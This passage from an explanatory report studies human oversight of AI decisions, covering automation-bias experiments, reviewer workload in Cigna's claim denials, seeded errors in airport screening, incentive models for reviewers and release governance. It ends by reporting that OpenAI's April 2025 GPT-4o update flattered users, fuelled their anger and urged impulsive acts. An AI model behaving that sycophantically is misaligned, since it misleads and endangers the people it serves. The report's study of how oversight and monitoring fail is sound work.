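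In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at about 70 on average for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, but the correct score was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct score was zero. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

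The labels influenced who received the drug, which created some of the evidence that seemed to support them. A physician who treated patients at the average rates in the first experiment would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only about 14 of the 30 others, because fewer of the others received the drug. To find out that the label was wrong, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI system may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and there is no other information. But this explains the early doses better than the final ratings, which physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The loan reviewers have less evidence to learn from than these physicians did, because they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

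### Effort and excessive doubt

Dell'Acqua tested his model by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging only the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received AI recommendations that were right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and were told roughly how accurate the recommendations were.

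Recruiters with the 75 per cent system worked harder, spending about 30 seconds on each application. Those with the 85 per cent system spent no longer than the 20 seconds that recruiters without AI spent. The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3 per cent of the time, those with the weaker system about 75.4 per cent, and those with the stronger one about 74.4 per cent. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.52). On a measure that gave more weight to confident answers, the group with the weaker system did better by a margin of borderline statistical significance.

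Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get better results from a lower-quality AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, because the stronger system would have scored 85 per cent without recruiters and their interventions lowered the score by about ten points. Collins also notes that the instructions described one system as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the experiment cannot show whether accuracy or wording changed the recruiters' behaviour. The experiment is decent evidence that people relax when they expect good advice, but it gives firms no good reason to buy a worse system.

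The recruiters also ignored good advice. Those with the flawless system were right only about 85 per cent of the time, although they had been told it was more than 99 per cent accurate. Doctors did the same in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, in which five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half from patients with a severely narrowed valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed about a fifth of the severe cases. The AI system flagged every severe case, but with its help they misdiagnosed only slightly fewer. Most of the errors involved a form of the disease with a low pressure difference across the valve, and in those cases the cardiologists often stuck to their own reading. A general warning to distrust the AI would probably have made them less accurate.

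Reviewers seem not quite good enough at judging when to defer to the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the loan reviewers do. If the bank's software is already more accurate than its staff, adding a reviewer to every decision could therefore make the decisions worse.

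### Workload arithmetic and the Cigna case

A deployer can calculate before launch how much time a reviewer will have for each case. A reviewer with 600 cases in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds per case. After subtracting half an hour for breaks and ten seconds per case to open the file and record a decision, 35 seconds remain. If each case took four minutes, the reviewer could read only 120 of the 600, even using the full eight hours.

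Actual reviews can be far shorter than this. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a process called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. Software compares the diagnosis on a claim with the procedure the doctor billed for. When they do not match, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one described handling 50 in ten seconds.

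At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At 48 seconds each they would take 4,000 hours, and at four minutes 20,000. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Even with 40 eight-hour working days and no other duties, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

In a press release, Cigna (2023) called this account an inaccurate portrayal of a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer statement, Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching, without algorithms, AI or machine learning, and says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. The check comes after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it, and Cigna says most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim. The treating doctor can resubmit with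 a different diagnosis code or appeal. Cigna also says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims and the savings go to its clients.

That statement gives no other figure for the time doctors spent. Cigna did tell ProPublica that it was incorrect to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Whether or not the software counts as AI, the case shows that a human signature can mean little when software prepares decisions in bulk. It is poor evidence of automation bias, though, because a doctor who never opens the file has no contrary evidence to overlook. The fault in such a case lies mainly with whoever designed the job.

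Appeals are a weak substitute for a proper first review. ProPublica followed a patient whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated that 5 per cent of people would appeal. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 out of 300,000 denials.

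The courts have not yet decided whether such reviews are lawful. A federal judge in California let part of a class action against Cigna proceed in March 2025, but found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to support their claims for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to a joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026).

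### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy for anchoring is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Earlier studies suggested that it could reduce over-reliance. It did not improve physicians' overall accuracy in assessing heart sounds, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's recommendation first.

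The physicians' independent judgements were sound enough, but they made errors when they revised them. This suggests that the bank could instead keep the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the software to a second person. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this, but Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has well-documented gains.

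Independent answers also make it easier to notice that a system is failing. Suppose reviewers choose between two answers and are right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They will disagree with a system that is 90 per cent accurate in 26 per cent of cases, made up of 8 per cent where only the reviewer is right and 18 per cent where only the system is. If the system's accuracy drops to 50 per cent, they will disagree half the time. A manager who sees that increase has reason to pause the system, even if no reviewer has noticed a problem. Schlicker and colleagues likewise see hospitals and developers as better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

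A reviewer who works out an answer before seeing the software's cannot skip the easy cases, so the bank would save little staff time on any file it handled this way. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the practice may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, which could justify using it on a sample of cases even if it does not make the decisions in those cases more accurate.

### Showing confidence and explanations

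Many developers try to help reviewers by showing how confident the system is or why it reached its answer. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference on average. One reason may be that a plausible explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. The review *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex cases. After seeing experts' reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.6 per cent of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6 per cent in the other direction.

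Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Participants who received explanations without this feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did an estimated 0.3 standard deviations better, but the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

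The finding still makes sense, because an explanation is useful to someone who can check it and has learned which kinds of explanation tend to be wrong. The bank should show "loss of income" beside the pay records from every employer, and tell reviewers when an applicant later proves that the reason was mistaken. Where reviewers rarely learn whether a decision was right, a deployer can plant known errors among real cases to give them some feedback. Someone should also check the system's confidence figures against current cases, because a malfunctioning system may keep reporting high confidence. When it reports 95 per cent confidence, it should be right about 95 times in 100.

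### Reviewing fewer cases and rotating staff

A smaller caseload gives reviewers time to read each file carefully, but the deployer has to choose the files well. Suppose a bank's AI system makes 600 recommendations a day, 30 of them wrong, and a careful reading catches 90 per cent of errors. If the reviewer reads 120 files chosen at random, they will contain about six errors, and the reviewer will catch about five. Skimming all 600 would catch six, even if the reviewer noticed only 20 per cent of the errors. If the bank can pick 120 files that contain 24 of the errors, the reviewer will catch about 22.

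*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to misjudge. The researchers did not compare how many errors each approach caught.

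There is little direct evidence on dividing the work. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis used a division of tasks between the person and the AI that was set in advance. On average, the person and AI together did better than either alone, but with so few results this may be chance. To catch some of the software's confident errors as well, the bank could reserve 20 of the 120 daily readings for files picked at random from those the software treats as clear. This will miss most individual errors, but over a few weeks it should reveal a common type of error.

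Reviewers who are given more time may not use it. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study had an hour for 44 applications, or about 82 seconds each, but those working without AI spent only 20 seconds on each. The applications were short and the hour also had to cover other questions, but the gap suggests that some of the bank's reviewers would not use their full four minutes either. The bank could ask reviewers to record one fact that they can find only by opening the file, such as the date of the latest payslip.

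Rotation is meant to reduce boredom and fatigue, but most of these experiments were too short to show whether it works. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were about as accurate in the second half of the scored applications as in the first, but that is little evidence about the seventh hour of a shift. Faas and colleagues support varied, sociable work based on their workshops and research on job satisfaction, but they did not measure its effect on error detection. A bank could reasonably move people between reviewing and other lending work every couple of hours, since this has little downside. It should not expect this to cure automation bias, which affects fresh reviewers too. Moving people to other jobs every few months has a clearer downside, because they take their knowledge of how the system fails with them.

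### Where human review improves results

Human review helps most when the reviewers are better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that in experiments where people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. They illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds from pictures, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but the two together were right only 69 per cent of the time.

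Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so reviewers are now probably at a disadvantage more often.

AI can also help reviewers perform better than they would alone, which matters where the law or the stakes require a person to decide. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With a language model's help, their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings, about 4 per cent, went from right to wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from human–AI teams, although they usually measured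 short-term performance on a task and seldom measured patient outcomes.

A person can also limit the damage from a failing system. In the heart-sound trial, the physicians did better than the AI in every block after the first, and in the last they caught more than half of its errors. That is a poor catch rate, but without the physicians none of those errors would have been caught. In the first block, when the system was working well, the physicians scored 81 per cent and the AI scored 90. A deployer may accept somewhat worse results when the system works well in return for protection when it fails, if failures are common or harmful enough. The deployer also has to consider whom the errors affect, since reviewers' decisions can widen or narrow differences between groups.

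The bank's reviewers are probably most useful in cases where they can find out something that the software cannot. A reviewer who rereads the same records and score just repeats the system's task. Instead, the reviewer can telephone the applicant and learn that she started a new job in April, and can ask the credit agency whether she still owes the old debt.

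## Measuring and paying for reviewers' attention

A bank that gives its reviewers enough time, full records and a telephone still has to find out whether they catch errors. It probably already has the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers overturn. Suppose they overturn 10 recommendations out of 1,000. The software may have made ten errors, all of which the reviewers caught, or it may have made 100, of which reviewers who were barely looking caught ten. The override rate is 1 per cent in both cases, but in the second the bank sent out 90 wrong decisions.

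### Override rates and remaining errors

Let p be the AI's error rate and q the reviewers' detection rate. Reviewers miss a fraction 1 − q of the AI's errors, so the remaining error rate is p(1 − q). If reviewers overturn only wrong recommendations, the override rate is pq. In the first case above, p is 1 per cent and q is 100 per cent, which leaves no errors. In the second, both are 10 per cent, which leaves an error rate of 9 per cent. The bank cannot work out q from the override rate unless it also knows how often the software is wrong.

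A high override rate isn't reassuring either, because reviewers also overturn correct recommendations. If the software is wrong in a share p of cases and reviewers overturn a share f of its correct recommendations, they add (1 − p)f to the remaining error rate. Suppose the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 75 per cent of its errors, leaving errors in 1.25 per cent of all decisions. If they also overturn 4 per cent of the correct recommendations, they add another 3.8 per cent. The total is 5.05 per cent, slightly worse than the bank would do without reviewers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to log each override with the reviewer's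 reasons.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how often they catch defects. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

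The bank may also need better evidence for legal reasons. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who rubber-stamps the rejection of candidates whom software has marked red. The regulator still counts those rejections as solely automated decisions.

To measure the detection rate directly, someone can reread a random sample of the files that reviewers confirmed, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. This finds real errors but takes a lot of reading. At the rates above, about 13 in every 1,000 confirmed recommendations are wrong, and an auditor spending four minutes on each file would need 67 hours to reread all 1,000 and find them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects discovered later in AI-generated research and development work, and whether a person had reviewed that work. This takes less effort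 but misses errors that nobody discovers, which would include most of the bank's wrongful refusals.

### Seeded errors in airport screening

A deployer can get an answer sooner by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and measuring the share that reviewers catch.

Airports have done this since at least 2000, when *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Orrd, 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was showing baggage screeners fake images of guns and explosives. The technique, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Airports typically do this to 1 to 4 per cent of bags. They also use the fakes to keep screeners alert, because people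 are worse at finding things that rarely appear. A deployer that plants errors for a month and then stops should therefore expect the detection rate to fall.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Airport security provides evidence from real work. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79 per cent)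 than of the fakes. So seeded errors are more useful for comparing reviewers, or following them over time, than for estimating exactly how many real errors get through.

Scoring individual reviewers reliably takes many seeded errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Average scores rose over time, though the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images. As scores approached the maximum, screeners became harder to tell apart, and by the last half-year the same reliability took 189 fakes. For decisions that affect a person's job, psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken between 357 and 728 fakes in half a year.

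Screeners can sometimes spot a fake because it looks wrong, as when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine images from an airport's system. Nearly one fake in six had this flaw, but it raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Easy bags, those with simple contents, distorted the results far more. When the researchers left them out, the detection rate fell by about ten points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. At the bank, the equivalent of an easy bag is a file in which the first line of the pay record contradicts the reason on the screen.

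Realistic errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first set was so basic that AI models quickly reached the top of the scale, and making good errors required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. The bank could avoid some of this work by reusing real errors that its reviewers have caught. Even then, seeded errors measure how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026). The bank would have had no reason to plant an error about a job change before it knew that its software misread them.

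Reviewers may also resent the tests. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those below a threshold. Bassetti's ethnographic study *Airport security contradictions* (2018) describes how a change involving threat image projection had unforeseen effects that may increase workers' resistance. The ICO nevertheless suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. A bank that tries this should tell reviewers that it plants errors and show them the result immediately, as the airport in Buser and colleagues' study did. It must also withdraw each planted recommendation before a letter goes out, and it should include some files that it knows the software got right, to identify reviewers who overturn everything.

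### How much a test of 60 errors shows

Suppose the bank plants 60 errors and its reviewers catch 45. The measured detection rate is 75 per cent, but with so few errors luck matters. A 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions, runs from roughly 63 to 84 per cent. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, about 0.8 to 1.9 per cent of cases would still be wrong after review. The bank would need about four times as many planted errors to halve the width of the interval. Sixty errors split among eight reviewers come to seven or eight each, far too few to judge anyone individually.

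The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the 60 errors were 30 debts that the applicant had already repaid, of which reviewers caught 28, and 30 misread job changes, of which they caught 17. If four-fifths of the software's real errors involve job changes, reviewers would catch about 64 per cent of real errors, compared with the measured 75 per cent.

Any such catch rate also holds only for the effort reviewers put in during the test. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this with an AI reviewer that looked for one wrong figure in a draft about company accounts. It caught a third of the seeded errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may not improve so neatly, but a bank that raises its reviewers' quota should still repeat the test.

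### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors, adding a second with the same miss rate cuts the misses to 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. When each misses a share m of errors and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is m² + r × m(1 − m). With m at 0.3 and r at 0.5, this is 19.5 per cent. The second reviewer then catches 35 per cent of the errors the first one missed, instead of the 70 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

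Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 46 per cent of the errors are hard, and each reviewer misses 65 per cent of those and none of the rest. Each then misses about 30 per cent of all errors, and both miss the same 19 per cent or so, even though they work separately. The overlap will probably be larger if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the file.

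A second reviewer therefore helps most when working from different evidence than the first. One could read the pay records while the other phones the applicant. The second reviewer could also be an AI system. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different language models were surprisingly uncorrelated in the errors they caught, though a bank cannot infer from this how often its staff and a model would miss the same errors.

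The bank can find out by testing both reviewers on the same seeded errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes that companies developing advanced AI report the share of seeded flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. Measuring the two layers together avoids assumptions about how correlated their misses are.

### The contracting paradox

Careful checking takes effort, and an employer usually cannot see how much effort a reviewer makes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have shown that paying for results may not solve this, because motivating people to check an AI becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

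In the simplest model, a careful check takes time and effort worth c to the reviewer, who earns a bonus B only for catching an error. A careful check catches one with probability pq, so the reviewer earns pqB per check on average. The reviewer will check carefully only if pqB is at least c, so the bonus must be at least c/(pq).

Suppose c is $2, q is 0.8, and the reviewer handles 120 files a day. The last column of the table shows what happens if the bank instead pays the same bonus for every correct decision.

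| AI's error rate | Minimum bonus | Errors caught in 100 working days | Average cost per file if every correct decision earns the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | 960 | $24.50 |
| 1% | $250 | 96 | $249.50 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | about 10 | $2,499.50 |

If the bank pays the bonus only for caught errors, its average cost stays at $2 a file, because it pays the $2,500 only once in 1,250 files. But few people would work carefully for two weeks on the chance of one large payment. Some might overturn doubtful cases in the hope of winning it, so the bank would have to verify every claim. The bank is also spending $2,500 on checking for each error caught, which makes sense only if an uncaught error would cost more.

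Paying for every correct decision is far worse. If the AI errs 0.1 per cent of the time, a reviewer who confirms everything unread is right 99.9 per cent of the time and earns almost as much as a careful one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) derives a similar free-riding effect in investment work, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

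*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result. In its model, the reviewer chooses effort e, which costs c(e) and gives a detection rate of q(e), with diminishing returns. The final decision is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). A little more effort raises that probability by p times the improvement in q, so as p shrinks, a flat reward for each correct decision must grow in proportion to 1/p to sustain the same effort.

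They then consider any payment rule in which more correct decisions never mean less pay, including random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy, and comparisons between reviewers. For reviewers who care only about average pay, the cost still grows without limit as p falls, at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. Their proof assumes a single payment rule that has to work at every error rate, so it does not rule out a rule an employer designs for one known error rate and applies to a very large batch of files.

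### Paying for seeded errors

Ordinary spot checks do little to motivate reviewers, because the AI was right about nearly every file the employer happens to pick, and a reviewer who confirmed such a file without reading it still passes. Yin and colleagues propose checking reviewers on files where the AI is wrong. In these "sentinel tasks", the errors are planted deliberately and reviewers earn a bonus for catching them.

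Each file becomes a sentinel task with probability ρ, and a reviewer who corrects it earns a bonus b. The reviewer adds effort as long as the expected gain, ρb times the improvement in q, exceeds the extra cost. This condition does not include the AI's own error rate, so the required bonus does not change as the software becomes more accurate. In the bank's simpler version, the bonus must be at least c/(ρq), which is $50 if the bank seeds 5 per cent of files. The average bonus is still $2 a file, but the reviewer now meets about six seeded errors a day and can earn something most days. The bank also has to prepare the errors and pay for the 24 minutes a day that each reviewer spends reading them.

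The remedy depends on several assumptions. Reviewers know the payment rule, the error rates and how effort affects detection, and they choose their effort to maximise their own payoff. They never overturn a correct recommendation, which rules out the false alarms that a bonus for finding errors might encourage. They also cannot identify the seeded files before reviewing them.

Yin and colleagues relax the last assumption in an appendix. If reviewers can only guess which files are seeded, their incentive to check an ordinary file depends on how likely they think it is to be seeded, and any probability above zero preserves some incentive. If they can identify every seeded file, they have no reason to check the others. Yin and colleagues consider the AI's own past errors the hardest to recognise as seeded, because they are real. Invented errors can also work if finding them requires the same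 careful reading as finding real ones.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on simulated workers, who labelled data from an opinion survey and a study of proteins and responded to bonuses as the model predicts. Sentinel tasks, together with a better choice of which cases to label, cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80 per cent for the survey and 70 per cent for the protein study. The method still did better than the alternatives when the workers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort. These results show that the scheme works if people respond roughly as the model assumes, but the experiments did not test whether human reviewers respond that way.

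A bank could also make checking more worthwhile by choosing which files people see. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025), people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of the files the bank selects this way, the minimum bonus for a caught error returns to $25. The bank would still need people to read a random sample of the confident cases.

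### Duty, liability and reputation

Besides any bonus, many reviewers want to do the job properly, and some could lose their licence, job or reputation over a mistake. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides how thoroughly to check an AI's output and suffers a personal loss if the work fails. The loss gives the worker a reason to check, but how much it affects the decision depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong.

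Suppose a missed error would cost a loan reviewer $1,000 in lost pay and prospects, and a careful check takes $2 of effort and catches 80 per cent of errors. With an error rate of 1 per cent, checking saves the reviewer $8 on average. At 0.1 per cent it saves 80 cents, so the reviewer has no financial reason to check. If the bank traces only one missed error in ten back to the person responsible, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 2.5 per cent. Concern for reputation weakens as an incentive in the same way if reputation suffers only when an error comes to light. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in a worker's ability to verify can abruptly shift them from checking to not checking at all, even though the workers in their model are fully rational and have no automation bias.

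Professional duty can work differently, because a reviewer who would feel bad about signing an unread file has a reason to read it however rarely the software is wrong. If avoiding that feeling is worth at least $2 to them, they need no bonus. The models give little indication of how many people are like this. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, mention intrinsic motivation as one reason workers make a minimal effort without extra incentives, and then ask what it costs to get more effort. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it gives no measurements.

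The evidence is mixed. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on each application when they had the more accurate of two imperfect AI systems, as the paradox predicts. But airport screeners almost never encounter a real bomb, so a reward for finding one could hardly keep them attentive. They still found 79 per cent of the items in covert tests. Duty may explain part of that result, but the screeners also saw fake threats regularly, got immediate feedback and knew that the airport was monitoring their scores, and the study cannot separate these influences.

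Employers may decide that careful review costs too much. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes acceptable work easier to a greater extent than careful work, so workers need a larger reward to choose careful work. In their model, some firms respond by replacing well-paid jobs that demand high effort with low-paid ones that don't, even where careful work would have created more value overall. A bank that did this would still have a reviewer confirming each refusal, but the reviewer would probably override the software less often, and managers could easily take that as a sign that the software had improved.

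## Judging whether a system is fit to release

Before reviewers look at any cases, someone at the bank has to decide whether the new credit-scoring system is good enough to use. Tests can show how many creditworthy applicants the system refuses, but the bank must still judge how many wrongful refusals are acceptable and whether one group of applicants may suffer more of them than another. Those are ethical judgements, and the bank can get them wrong even if its tests are accurate.

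### By whose standard a judgement is wrong

"Misaligned ethical judgement" can mean several things. Suppose a bank tests a new version of its lending software on old applications from people who repaid their loans. The software refuses 12 per cent of those who had recently changed jobs and 4 per cent of the others. One applicant in eight had recently changed jobs, so the overall rate of wrongful refusals is 5 per cent.

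The head of lending may know all this and approve the release anyway, because a wrongly refused applicant costs the bank little. The people affected would reject the values behind that judgement, so it is wrong by their standard. But they may also disagree with one another. Applicants with patchy records want a lower cutoff, while savers whose money the bank lends may want a higher one. The bank can ask them, or it can rely on discrimination law and its own published promises, which are easier to consult but may lag behind what people think is fair.

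Alternatively, the head of lending may care about equal treatment but have seen only the overall figure of 5 per cent. Their values are then sound, but their judgement is wrong by their own standard, because seeing the figures for each group would have changed it.

A modeller might also show the head of lending those figures and ask for a delay, and the head of lending might refuse because the bank has already announced the launch. In this case, someone saw the problem but lacked the power to act on it. The decision is wrong by the modeller's standard, but the modeller could be mistaken. An outsider can say only that two employees disagreed, unless both had accepted a standard before the dispute, such as a written policy on equal treatment.

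A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. Figures for each group would help a manager who hadn't seen them, but not one who doesn't care. A procedure for raising objections doesn't help if nobody has noticed anything wrong.

### Steps in a release decision

A careful release decision needs criteria fixed before testing, a named person with a veto, a record of dissent, and a rule for withdrawing the system. Commercial pressure can weaken all four, and so can the normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people growing used to warning signs that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Earlier shuttle flights had come back with damaged seals in their booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed during a launch and seven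 people died.

The bank could decide in April that the system may refuse no more than 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants in any group. The 12 per cent figure in the May results would then clearly fail. If the bank waits for the results before choosing a criterion, someone will point out that the overall rate is 5 per cent and propose judging the system by that instead.

Competition can lead a developer to loosen even a published criterion. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). Such a clause can be justified, because holding back a product protects fewer people once a similar one is on sale. But it also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Criteria do need revising as knowledge improves, and OpenAI's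 *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to keep developing the separate framework it uses for the most serious risks. A developer can guard against revising criteria for its own convenience by applying any change only to the next release, not the one it is testing.

Normalisation of deviance weakens criteria more slowly, especially if the bank compares each version only with the previous one. If each version may be up to one percentage point worse than its predecessor, the rate of wrongful refusals could rise from 4 to 9 per cent over five releases without any release breaking the rule. A fixed ceiling on the rate would prevent this.

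Even where a joint release board collects objections, the person with the veto should be able to stop the release without anyone's permission, and should not earn a bonus for launching on time. Using the veto is commercially awkward because the finance department can calculate what a month's delay costs, while nobody can identify the applicants it protected. If ten releases pass without a veto, colleagues may start to treat the veto as a formality and expect its holder to prove that the system is unsafe, when the launch team should have to show that it is safe.

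A record of dissent should contain the objection, the evidence for it and the decision-maker's reply, all written before the launch. As the deadline approaches, people tend to soften their objections or raise them only in conversation. Repetition also weakens an objection. If modellers warn about the same problem before three releases and no scandal follows, their fourth warning will look like a habit. Requiring the decision-maker's reply to name a test that would settle the question makes the warning harder to dismiss.

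The rule for withdrawal should specify what result will make the bank withdraw the system, who will withdraw it, and what will replace it. For example, the bank could keep the old version running for three months and return to it if complaints from job changers exceed a set number in any week. Without such a rule, managers have an incentive to wait for more data, because withdrawal loses revenue and looks like an admission of fault. Meanwhile, a number of complaints that would have alarmed everyone on the first day seems normal by the third month.

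### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), so even a short-lived fault could reach many people.

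OpenAI ran the update on standard sets of test questions, and in-house experts spent time talking to it in what the company informally called "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The test scores were generally good, and the users seemed to like the update.

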